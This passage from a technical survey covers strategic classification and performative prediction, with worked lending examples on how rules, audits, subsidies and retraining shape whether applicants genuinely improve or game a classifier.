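Ahmadi and colleagues proved that this procedure achieves the most good acceptances possible without any bad ones. The people it accepts include everyone who could be accepted and qualified under any set of criteria that attracts no gaming. The order of removal matters because removing a criterion can cause gaming. If the lender had removed the course but kept the profile, B would have switched from improving to gaming.

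Insisting on no bad loans excludes C and D, who would both have repaid but cannot qualify once the profile is gone. Keeping the profile would have led to three good loans and one bad one, instead of two good loans. A lender might prefer that, but finding the best list is NP-hard when the designer allows a set number of bad acceptances.

Even if the lender doesn't know everyone's costs in advance, it can publish the full list of criteria, see which criterion each borrower meets and whether she repays, and remove any criterion that leads to a default. With four criteria, about 350 applicants are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that at most 5% of applicants receive bad loans. The share who receive good loans is then within 5 percentage points of the most that any list with no bad loans could achieve. If the lender could observe everyone's costs and the result of each option, it would need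 about 116 applicants. Both figures assume that a default proves that the borrower gamed the criterion. In practice, some well-qualified borrowers default because they lose their jobs, so a lender that followed the procedure literally could end up removing every criterion.

Ahmadi and colleagues also analysed linear rules for people who change only the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost. If the true qualification rule would lead people to change an improvable feature, the designer should publish that rule. If it would lead them to change a manipulable feature, the designer can raise the threshold by the amount people can gain from manipulation, which gives correct decisions but encourages nobody to improve. The paper gives an algorithm that determines whether another linear rule can classify everyone correctly and lead everyone who can become qualified to do so.

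Whether someone improves or games the classifier may also depend on how far she is from the threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can improve, manipulate or do nothing, when the result of either kind of effort may be uncertain. Some people manipulate because it takes less effort, even though they risk rejection and improving would guarantee acceptance. When improvement takes moderate effort, it is too much for people far from the threshold.

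A single threshold offers those people nothing to aim for. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026), a doctoral thesis, develops methods for setting several reachable targets to maximise people's total improvement. A lender could offer a small loan at $6,000 in savings and a full loan at $8,000, which would give someone with $5,000 a reason to start saving. But someone who would have saved $8,000 might settle for the small loan instead. The thesis also covers how to guide people in reversing an unfavourable decision, and how to choose which role models to show people so that as many as possible follow a good example.

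### Choosing among the objectives

Most of these methods rely on knowing the true effect of each feature, on people being unable to game the classifier, or on something else the lender would have to find out. The choice of method therefore depends on what the lender can credibly claim to know as well as on what it wants.

| Designer's aim | Method | What the designer must know | What it guarantees | When to avoid it |
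| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induce a particular kind of effort | Kleinberg and Raghavan | How much each action contributes to each feature | Finds suitable weights, or shows that none exist | People differ widely, or the decision is yes or no |
| Raise the population's average quality | Haghtalab and colleagues | True effects of features, costs and where people start | At least about a quarter of the best possible gain for yes-or-no rules | Wrong acceptances are expensive |
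| Give predictions that are safe to follow | Rosenfeld and colleagues | How people act on predictions, and that covariate shift holds | No general guarantee of improvement | People can game, or will move far from the data |
| Use people's own knowledge to make better decisions | Levanon and Rosenfeld | What people want, what they know and their costs | A limit on error after adaptation, with fixed labels | The aim is to make people more qualified |
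| Classify accurately when people improve | Attias and colleagues | That changes are genuine and labels are correct | Low error for suitable families of rules, and zero in some cases | People can game, or the designer wants as much improvement as possible |
| Accept as many qualified people as possible and nobody unqualified | Ahmadi and colleagues | A list of criteria, and either people's options or their outcomes after adapting | The best possible list for the people in the data | Qualified people sometimes fail by chance, or the designer can tolerate some bad acceptances |

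## Unequal costs, audits and subsidies

Most of these methods take people's costs as given and assume they are the same for everyone. In practice, one applicant might pay someone to rewrite her profile while another has to do it herself after a night shift. A designer may also be able to change these costs, for example by checking applicants' claims or paying for part of their improvement.

### The same features at a different cost

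Chen and colleagues compare two people who have identical features and find improvement equally hard, but one of them finds manipulation harder. If the rule gives any weight to the manipulable feature, that person's cost of being accepted is higher. In the best-response formula, closing a gap g costs g/√Ω, and the manipulable feature adds less to that person's Ω because manipulation is harder for them.

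Suppose a profile point costs the first applicant 0.45, as before, and costs the second twice as much. Both are 1.5 below the threshold.

| | Weights (0.8, 0.6) | Weights (0.95, 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to the first applicant | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Cost to the second applicant | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| Extra savings by the first | $490 | $1,050 |
| Extra savings by the second | $1,100 | $1,400 |
| Largest gap the first will close | 3.12 | 2.33 |
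| Largest gap the second will close | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Moving weight from the profile to savings shrinks the difference in cost from 0.48 to 0.20, mostly by raising the first applicant's cost. The second applicant saves more under both rules, so she gets some real improvement for her extra cost. But if both had been 2.2 below the threshold, the first would have got the loan under either rule and the second would have given up.

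### What stricter rules cost qualified people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the effect of a rule on the people it ought to accept. They define its social burden as

E[lowest cost of getting accepted | y = +1]

Social burden is the average cost to qualified people of being accepted, including those who would find the cost too high and give up. Milli and colleagues treat all adaptation as gaming. They also assume that features indicating a higher chance of a good outcome cost more to reach, and that moving to worse features costs nothing. They prove that, under these assumptions, any rule that is more accurate after adaptation than the ordinary rule also has a higher social burden.

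For example, suppose a lender looks only at savings balances, and people who really have at least $8,000 repay. Anyone can inflate their balance at a cost of 0.8 per $1,000, so people will inflate theirs by as much as $2,500. Five qualified applicants have $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000.

| Threshold | Lowest true balance accepted | Average cost to the five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8,000 | $5,500 | 0 |
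| $9,250 | $6,750 | 0.24 |
| $10,500 | $8,000 | 0.72 |

The highest threshold eliminates mistakes, but it places an average burden on qualified applicants of more than a third of what a loan is worth to them. The middle threshold halves the range of balances that the lender wrongly accepts and imposes a third of that burden. Milli and colleagues argue that designers should often choose such a compromise. For instance, an aid organisation after a disaster must avoid wasting supplies on people who exaggerate, but the people who most need help may find it very hard to change their features.

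If a second group has the same balances but each change costs it twice as much, its burden is 0.48 at the middle threshold and 1.44 at the highest, so the difference between the groups grows from 0.24 to 0.72. Milli and colleagues proved that a higher threshold never narrows this difference when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's.

A similar difference can arise even if costs are equal. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. Milli and colleagues used real scores and repayments, but had to assume what it costs to raise a score.

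### Errors that favour people with lower costs

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) ask who is misclassified when a designer must publish one rule for both groups. In the example above, members of the second group will inflate their balances by at most $1,250, so a threshold of $9,250 classifies them perfectly. The first group needs a threshold of $10,500.

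At $9,250, the lender wrongly accepts people in the first group with true balances between $6,750 and $8,000. At $10,500, it wrongly rejects people in the second group with true balances between $8,000 and $9,250. Any threshold in between produces some of each mistake. Hu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for cases where the true standard for the high-cost group is no higher than for the other group. However the designer weights the two kinds of error, the best rule wrongly accepts only people with low costs and wrongly rejects only people with high costs. If the groups are the same size and balances are evenly spread, every threshold from $9,250 to $10,500 makes the same number of mistakes, so the lender's choice only changes how they are divided between the groups.

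Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the second group's costs, an obvious remedy, can harm both groups. In one of their examples, acceptance is worth 1 and people have a single feature between 0 and 1. Without a subsidy, the designer's best threshold is 0.398, which classifies the high-cost group perfectly but wrongly accepts some of the low-cost group. With a subsidy, the designer pays 44% of the high-cost group's costs and raises the threshold to 0.546. This corrects the mistakes about the low-cost group, but the designer now wrongly rejects people in the high-cost group with values between 0.3 and 0.348. Someone in that group with a value of 0.35 is still accepted, but her cost rises from 0.47 to 0.99 despite the subsidy. The subsidy benefits the designer but nobody in either group.

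The harm comes from the higher threshold, which the subsidy makes attractive to the designer. Hu and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants to help could offer the subsidy without changing its decisions. Their result concerns a subsidy for manipulation, which does not make people better qualified.

### When no rule makes honest effort worthwhile

Some rule can make an honest action worthwhile unless other actions would raise every feature by at least as much at lower cost. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this test, which Kleinberg and Raghavan applied to studying and cheating. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) describes it as impossible to encourage improvement through a single decision when improvement costs more than gaming, unless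 the designer has another instrument, such as a subsidy. That claim is too broad because it leaves out how much each action raises the features.

Suppose an applicant can raise her balance by $1,000 either by saving, at a cost of 0.8, or by borrowing from a relative for a week, at a cost of 0.3. Any weight on the balance rewards both equally, so she borrows. Now suppose steady work costs 0.8 and adds both $1,000 to her balance and one point to her profile, while faking either gain costs 0.5. Faking one gain costs less than working, but faking both costs 1.0. If a rule gives $1,000 and one profile point equal weight, working raises her score by 2.5 per unit of cost and faking raises it by 2, so she works.

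The claim is therefore correct for a single decision if gaming can reproduce every effect of honest effort at lower cost, and if costs rise in proportion to the change. Under Chen and colleagues' weighted distance, people combine gaming with honest effort. If borrowing has an ease of 5 and saving an ease of 1, a sixth of the increase in her balance is real saving. The lender still cannot raise that share by changing the classifier's weights, because both actions affect the same feature.

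### Audits that make faking riskier

One way to change the comparison is to check what applicants claim. In the model of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, the designer publishes a linear rule together with the probability p of detecting a fake on each feature. Let K be what a faker loses if caught, which is the value of acceptance plus any penalty. The full cost of faking is then

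cost of the fake + p × K

Faking stops being worthwhile once its total cost reaches the cost of the cheapest honest route or the value of acceptance, whichever is lower. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential, inflate her income or overstate her assets. Acceptance is worth 1 and K is 2.

| Route to acceptance | No audits | 5% detected | 20% detected | 40% detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
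| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

She overstates her assets if 5% of fakes are detected, but earns the credential if 40% are. Detecting just 20% of fakes about assets and 15% of those about income would remove the advantage of faking. Two institutions with the same rule and costs can therefore see opposite behaviour if one checks more.

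If the credential cost her 1.2, she would give up under the same audits, since acceptance is worth only 1. The designer would avoid a bad acceptance but get no improvement. People with high costs of honest effort are more likely to be in this position, so audits alone may leave the high-cost group further behind.

Audits can also harm honest applicants. Suppose that half of applicants are qualified and the rest can get accepted only by faking, at a cost of 0.2. If K is again 2, detecting 40% of fakes is enough to deter them all. Suppose also that an honest person's chance of being wrongly accused is a tenth of a faker's chance of being caught. The share of correct decisions is 63.5% when audits detect 30% of fakes, 98% at 40% and 96% at 80%. Above 40%, all faking is already deterred, so stricter audits only produce more false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that accuracy peaks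 at the level that just deters faking, provided false accusations are not too common at that level.

Applicants respond only to p × K, so halving the checks and doubling the penalty deters them just as much. But a designer that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer few checks and severe penalties. When Ebrahimi and Franceschetti include that harm and assume it grows faster than the penalty, the best policy for society has more checks and milder penalties.

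The model assumes that the chance of detection depends on which features people fake and not on how much they fake them. If small fakes are harder to detect, people may spread their faking over several features. If people can fake different combinations of features and the designer has a fixed limit on inspections, finding the best way to allocate inspections is NP-hard, although the designer can solve the problem exactly when there are only a few features to check. The evidence for the model so far consists of proofs and simulations.

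Audits help a lender more against borrowed balances than against polished profiles. A bank history can show that money arrived last week, but a profile can be accurate and well written without making the applicant more likely to repay. If the profile contains checkable claims, auditing them could let the lender keep a useful predictor that it would otherwise have to drop.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also describe earlier work on audits. In one model, the designer can inspect only a limited number of people and corrects any false report it finds. In another, the designer announces audits and fines to steer people towards genuine improvement, and sometimes gets better results by spending part of the audit budget on subsidies.

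### Subsidies that make improvement cheaper

Jin and colleagues model a designer who discounts honest actions, for example by making tutoring cheaper. Agents choose the action that raises their score most per unit of cost, so the discount has to make improvement at least as good value as gaming:

smallest discount = cost of improving − (points from improving ÷ points from gaming) × cost of gaming

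Saving $1,000 costs 0.8 and borrowing it costs 0.3, and both add the same number of points, so the discount on saving must be 0.5 per $1,000 to make the costs equal. An applicant who is $2,000 short then faces a cost of 0.6 either way. Jin and colleagues assume that people choose improvement when the costs are equal, but a cautious lender would offer a slightly larger discount.

Suppose the loan is worth $1,000 to her, so that each unit of cost is $500 and the discount of 1.0 units is $500. If a default costs the lender $2,000 and saving the money raises her chance of repaying by 30 percentage points, the lender gains $600 on average before paying for the discount, so it should pay. If her chance rises by only 20 points, the lender gains $400 and should not pay.

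The same calculation shows why subsidies can widen the difference between groups. If both saving and borrowing cost a second applicant twice as much, the discount has to double to $1,000. A lender that gains $600 from either applicant's improvement will subsidise only the first. Jin and colleagues proved that when two groups start with the same qualifications but have different costs, a self-interested designer's subsidy increases the difference in how much the groups improve.

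Jin and colleagues also consider a third party, such as a government, that pays the subsidies and charges the designer for the better decisions that result. To assess fairness, they compare the groups' improvement, their acceptance rates and the share of qualified people who are accepted. When the groups differ only in costs, the gaps on these measures are smallest under a third party that aims to reduce them, larger with no subsidy, and larger again under the designer's own subsidy. They are largest under a third party that maximises total improvement, because it spends more on the people who are cheapest to help. Some of these gaps can be equal.

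In simulations based on American credit scores, the third party that aimed for fairness greatly reduced the gaps and still produced more improvement than the designer's own subsidy. Jin and colleagues chose the costs themselves, making improvement twice as costly as gaming, so the simulations do not show how large these effects would be among real borrowers.

A subsidy of this kind also requires the designer to distinguish honest actions from gaming. If a lender paid a bonus for higher balances, people could borrow from relatives to collect it. The lender could instead pay for a budgeting course, or match deposits that stay in an account for a year.

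### Decisions in several stages

Huang and colleagues look for a way to encourage improvement without audits or subsidies. In their model, an agent faces a series of increasingly hard tests, such as exams or promotions. At each step she can move up a level, move down or stay, and higher levels bring larger rewards. Gaming raises only her current test result, while improvement carries over to the next test, minus the fraction she loses as skills fade.

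In a simplified example, a borrower has to show an extra $1,000 at each of several loan decisions, and she loses a tenth of any real savings between decisions. Saving costs her 0.8 at first and 0.08 each time she replaces the lost tenth, while borrowing from a relative costs 0.3 every time. Saving therefore has the lower total cost if there are four or more decisions.

| Number of decisions | Total cost of saving | Total cost of borrowing |
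| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.20 |

Saving becomes cheaper at the fourth decision, although borrowing is cheaper for each decision taken separately.

Huang and colleagues compare an agent who only improves with one who only games, each choosing the amount of effort that gives the best immediate result. They prove that if the tests get harder in small enough steps, the improving agent does at least as well in the long run. The guarantee can fail if gaming costs much less than improving or if the rewards are very large. In simulations where a unit of improvement cost 0.80 and a unit of gaming 0.75, the improving agent's advantage grew as the designer divided the same total increase in difficulty into more levels.

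This theorem does not show that people would choose to be honest. An agent who could choose between improving and gaming, and looked only one step ahead, would still game every time because gaming costs less. Huang and colleagues also trained a simulated agent to maximise its rewards over a long period, and found that it could put more effort into improvement than into gaming, especially when the steps between levels were small. They leave a full analysis of farsighted agents to future work. In another simulation, occasional honesty made the classifier less accurate, because agents who improved less than about a tenth of the time reached more levels at which they could cheat.

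A series of increasingly large loans could therefore give borrowers a reason to save, even if each lending decision on its own would reward faking. This would work best against tricks that people have to repeat, such as borrowing money for a week. A polished profile can last as long as real savings, so polishing one would still be easier than saving even if more loans were added to the series.

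## Retraining after the classifier is deployed

Lenders usually refit their rule every few months to recent applicants, whose savings and profiles already reflect the previous rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this cycle in *Performative Prediction* (2021). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

### From a model to the data it produces

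Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights w. The theory uses a map D, which takes each model θ to the population D(θ) that results from deploying it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on one person's features and outcome z = (x, y), its performative risk is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people in D(θ)

Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the people being classified. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data its own deployment produces, no other model has a lower loss.

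A designer can test for stability by refitting the model to the newest data and seeing whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is harder to confirm because the designer would have to know how every other model would perform on the population that model would produce.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. To get D(θ), the designer takes the original population, replaces each person's features x with the best response Δ(x) and keeps the old labels. If ℓ counts mistakes, the performative risk is the strategic error, or the improvement-aware error if the designer instead draws new labels using η(Δ(x)). Performative prediction assumes that the data change smoothly as the model changes. As Podimata notes, it does not model what agents want.

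### When retraining settles down

Suppose a lender publishes a prediction θ of applicants' average savings, in thousands of dollars. Applicants treat it as a target, so their average savings become 1 + 0.5θ. The lender minimises squared error by predicting the average it last observed. Starting from θ = 0, it observes an average of 1 and predicts 1. With further retraining, the average rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. At 2 the prediction is correct, and retraining no longer changes it.

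If 0.5 becomes 1.2, the predictions are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing without limit. The equation θ = 1 + 1.2θ still has a solution, −5, but each round moves the lender's prediction further from it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the population can shift for each unit of change in θ. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that people's data would have to move to turn one population into the other.
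- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, its minimum curvature as θ varies. If the loss curves steeply around its minimum, a small change in the data moves that minimum only slightly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The example uses the loss ½(y − θ)², for which β and γ are both 1, so this factor is 0.5 in the version that converges and 1.2 in the one that does not.

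Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing, even when people respond weakly. Suppose the loss is yθ, which has no curvature in θ, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. Deploying θ changes y to 0.1θ. If θ starts at 1, y becomes 0.1 and the best new θ is −1. Then y becomes −0.1 and the best θ is 1 again, so retraining alternates between the two values forever.

A designer can increase the curvature by penalising large values of θ. Adding ½θ² to the loss in the version with 1.2 gives predictions of 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and so on, approaching 1.25. But when the lender predicts 1.25, average savings are 2.5, so retraining settles on half the true average. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that such penalties can eliminate the meaningful stable models.

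Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on credit data from 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but not when they were easy to change. The simulation kept labels fixed and assumed that everyone changed their features by the same amount, which would not happen with a yes-or-no loan decision.

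### When no single model is stable

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ exceeds 1. This makes it as hard as finding equilibria in general games, a problem with no known efficient method. The problem can be this hard even when εβ/γ is barely above 1, the loss is squared error and the population responds linearly. A single weight is easy to solve for by hand, but with many weights, a designer who learns only by deploying and refitting models may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of weights.

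They leave open how hard it is to find a stable rule in the standard strategic classification game, though they suspect it may be easier. They showed that even a local optimum, a rule the designer cannot improve by changing the decision for one set of features, is hard to find in general.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the designer choose at random among several models. Suppose a lender predicts the chance that borrowers will fall behind. If the prediction is above 50%, the lender pays for a counsellor and nobody falls behind; otherwise, everybody does. No single prediction is stable, and a lender that refits to the latest data alternates between predicting 0% and 100%.

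If the lender refits its model to all the data collected so far, its predictions are 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and so on, approaching 50%. Borrowers fall behind in half of the rounds. If the lender picks one of these predictions at random, its average squared error approaches 0.25, and no fixed prediction would do better on the same data. This random mixture of models is therefore stable, even though no individual model in it is stable.

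Farina and Perdomo proved that retraining works however people respond, provided that the designer uses a no-regret method. The average loss of such a method approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. After T rounds, the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/√T for convex losses in general, and roughly to 1/T for squared error.

### A stable model may not be the best one

In the savings example, the prediction of 2 is both stable and optimal. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal predictions can differ. In a lending version, X is +1 for people with steady jobs and −1 for an equal number without them. The lender predicts that the chance of repaying is 0.5 + θX. A higher predicted chance brings a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier, so the true chance is 0.5 + μX + εθX. With squared error, the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal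 θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the results when μ and ε are both 0.2.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, with and without steady jobs | Actual repayment | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to data from before deployment | 0.20 | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

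The stable model's predictions come true. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but it still has the lowest error because they make the outcomes more certain. More people with steady jobs repay and fewer people without them do, so the lender gains accuracy partly by making risky borrowers default more often. Overall repayment is 50% under all three models.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. A designer can learn, by fitting the current population better, or steer, by moving people towards a population that is easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

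If people respond weakly, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. With stronger responses, a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

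For example, suppose a lender rewards savers at a level θ between 0 and 1. The reward costs the lender ½θ² and earns it θy, where y is how much people save in response. If y = 0.8θ, the lender's profit is 0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 1. But a lender that retrains treats the latest y as fixed, and then the most profitable level appears to be θ = y. If it starts at θ = 1, it sees y = 0.8 and lowers θ to 0.8, then to 0.64, and eventually to almost 0. The stable point is θ = 0, where profit is lowest.

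### Why low error does not imply improvement

Suppose every applicant has $6,000 saved, people repay if they have at least $8,000, and savings are the only feature. As before, saving $1,000 costs 0.8 and acceptance is worth 2, so people will save up to $2,500 more.

| Threshold | What applicants do | Result | Error | Share qualified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9,000 | Save nothing | The lender rejects everyone | 0% | 0% |
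| $8,000 | Save $2,000 | Everyone gets a loan and repays | 0% | 100% |
| $7,000 | Save $1,000 | Everyone gets a loan and defaults | 100% | 0% |

Rejecting everyone is stable and performatively optimal. No one has a reason to save, so everyone stays unqualified and every rejection is correct. The $8,000 threshold is equally accurate and leaves everyone qualified, but retraining gives the lender no reason to switch to it. Under the $9,000 threshold, the data contain only people with $6,000 who would default. All three thresholds reject them, so the lender cannot tell from the data that one alternative would work very well and the other very badly.

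To choose between the two accurate rules, the designer must put an explicit value on outcomes. One way is to minimise

error − v × share of people who end up qualified

The $8,000 threshold is better for any positive v. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) makes the same distinction between forecasting outcomes and steering them. Squared error rewards accurate predictions whether or not the outcomes are good, while a loss that counts only bad outcomes ignores accuracy.

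Chen and colleagues' constructive adaptation risk penalises rejecting everyone, but it does not distinguish between the other two thresholds. Both reject people at their original savings and let them gain acceptance by saving more, so both have a risk of zero. The designer therefore has to value qualification itself as well as acceptance after improvement, which means estimating qualification or measuring it after deployment.

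The lender's position is worse in practice because it sees repayment only from people it accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on these people alone can mislead a designer even if nobody adapts. In their example, everyone would repay, and the only feature is +1 for 10% of people and −1 for the rest. If the model has a single weight and no constant, that weight should be zero. But if the lender starts with a positive weight, it accepts only the people at +1, sees them all repay and raises the weight as far as it can.

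Valdrighi and colleagues suggest giving each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and training against the worst case in that range. One round of this robust retraining then differs from retraining with every label by at most an amount proportional to

share rejected × average width of their ranges

If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and knows each one's chance of repaying to within a range of 20 percentage points, this product is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If it rejects everyone and knows nothing about them, the product is 1, its maximum. In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with complete labels. But it is designed to stay close to the stable model, which could itself reject everyone.

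### Learning from varied deployments

To find the $8,000 threshold, the lender has to predict how people would respond to it or try it out. Lin and Zrnic's plug-in method does both by deploying different rules and fitting a model of how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe alternatives that do not need such a model.

One method is to change the weights slightly, check how the performative risk changes, and continue in the direction that lowers it. This can get stuck if the risk has several local minima or flat regions. In the savings example, lowering the threshold from $9,000 to $8,900 would change nothing, so the lender would have no reason to lower it further.

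A broader search borrows from bandit algorithms, which balance trying new options against using ones that already work well. After deploying θ, the designer can calculate the loss that any other model θ′ would have on the resulting data. The only thing it does not know is how the population would shift if it deployed θ′. If the population and the loss change smoothly,

PR(θ′) is within Lε × (distance between θ and θ′) of the calculated loss

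Suppose a candidate rule's calculated loss is 0.30 and the shift could change it by at most 0.05. Its performative risk is then at least 0.25, so a lender that has already deployed a rule with a performative risk of 0.20 can discard the candidate without trying it on anyone.

This reasoning would fail in the savings example, because everyone starts saving at the same time when the threshold comes within reach. A population with varied savings would respond more gradually. Most research has focused on stable models rather than optimal ones, because finding optimal models requires much stricter assumptions, as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) explains.

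### When a prediction changes the outcome directly

A lender's prediction can alter repayment even if applicants never change their features. If the lender rates a borrower as risky, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kim and Perdomo call this outcome performativity. In their model, the chance of a good outcome, p*(x, ŷ), depends on the person's features x and the prediction or decision ŷ. The model excludes strategic classification because x stays the same.

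If the lender knew p*, it could choose the best decision for each person under any objective. Kim and Perdomo proved that the lender can make nearly optimal decisions without learning p* in full. If it assigns decisions at random for a while, it can learn a single predictor that gives such decisions for a set of objectives, including conflicting ones. The lender could then compare several values of v without training a new model for each.

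Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when ordinary records are enough to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a person's features. They treat the old prediction as another feature, so the designer must have recorded it. If the old model always gave the same prediction to people with the same features, the designer generally cannot separate the two effects.

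The effect of predictions on outcomes can be identified under some conditions, for example if the old predictions contained some randomness or took only a few values. Suppose a lender uses its predictions to assign each borrower one of two interest rates. Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical but pay different rates, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff shows the effect of the rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that the effect can be identified when the old model was more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes.

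Without this information, retraining can undo a successful intervention. If a lender gives risky borrowers free counselling and they repay, a retrained model may classify similar people as safe, and the lender may stop offering them counselling. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this kind of naive updating can make models worse.

### Adaptation over several rounds

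The basic theory assumes that a model produces the same data every time it is deployed, which is unrealistic if people keep what they have saved. Applicants with $6,000 will not save for a $9,000 threshold, because the cost is 2.4. But if the lender first sets the threshold at $8,000 and they reach it, saving another $1,000 for the next loan costs only 0.8. So whether the $9,000 threshold leads people to save depends on the threshold that came before it. Farina and Perdomo's result also covers populations that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

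*Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of effort to several rounds, with some effort carrying over to later rounds. The designer announces the rule for every round in advance, and agents maximise their total score.

Take the earlier case in which no choice of weights makes studying worthwhile in a single term. An hour of studying adds 1 point to both the test and the homework grade, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. With equal weights, studying raises the final grade by 1 point, and cheating or copying raises it by 1.5. Suppose instead that there are three terms, the student has an hour in each, and knowledge lasts:

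| Term | Total points from an hour of studying | Total points from an hour of cheating or copying | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Study |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Study |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Cheat or copy |

With more terms, a student would spend a larger share of her time studying. Harris and colleagues proved that designers can encourage a wider range of effort over several rounds than in one, and that weighted sums work as well as more complicated rules that reward higher features. They also found that changing the weights from round to round can be better than keeping them fixed.

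A student who knows that later terms will reward her knowledge has a reason to study now. Frequent retraining could weaken this incentive. If a lender may reduce the weight on savings next year, an applicant has less reason to build them up now. A lender that wants to encourage long-term saving could commit to a minimum weight on savings and let retraining adjust the rest of the rule.

### How far adapted data generalise

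Designers often retrain on a sample, such as the customers of one branch, and then use the model more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works when the sample, the wider population or both respond to the predictions. They found a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. The more people in the sample a model changes, the weaker the guarantee about how it will perform on others. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

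They illustrated their results with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed at least one recorded feature. The theory guarantees with 95% confidence that a retrained model's logistic loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30. This limit is loose, since predicting a 50% probability for everyone gives a loss of only 0.69. Feature changes in the sample account for 0.29 of the 0.30 and sampling error for 0.01, so collecting more records would barely help if the same share of people changed.

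Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the model fitted before anyone adapted has the strongest guarantee on the wider population. They recommend using later data to estimate how many people respond, which can tighten that guarantee. But their theory assumes almost nothing about how people respond, and the model with the strongest guarantee is not always the most accurate. A lender that can predict which applicants will save and which will only make their profiles look better may do better by training on those predictions.

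## Testing whether a classifier produced improvement

To find out whether applicants became better borrowers, the lender must measure outcomes after they adapt, however it trains its rule. One accuracy figure cannot separate improvement from gaming, so the lender needs the five measurements in the table, which also lists experiments that include each one. Only the phone experiment in Kenya, which *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes in detail, measured how real people responded to a rule. The other experiments simulated the responses.

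| Measure | What it shows | Experiments that include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error before adaptation | How well the rule fits people as they were in the records | Chen and colleagues; Björkegren and colleagues |
| Error after adaptation, against old labels | How much people's responses mislead the rule if no true outcome changes | Chen and colleagues, assuming pure manipulation; Björkegren and colleagues |
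| Error after adaptation, against new labels | How often decisions are wrong once outcomes have changed | Horowitz and Rosenfeld; Shrivastava and colleagues |
| Acceptance | How many people get a favourable decision | Chen and colleagues, for unqualified people and assuming pure improvement |
| Change in the true outcome | How many more people are qualified | Shrivastava and colleagues, with simulated labels |

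Shrivastava and colleagues define the improvement rate as the share of unqualified people who adapted and then received a positive simulated label. Chen and colleagues use the same term for a measure of acceptance.

### Four training methods compared

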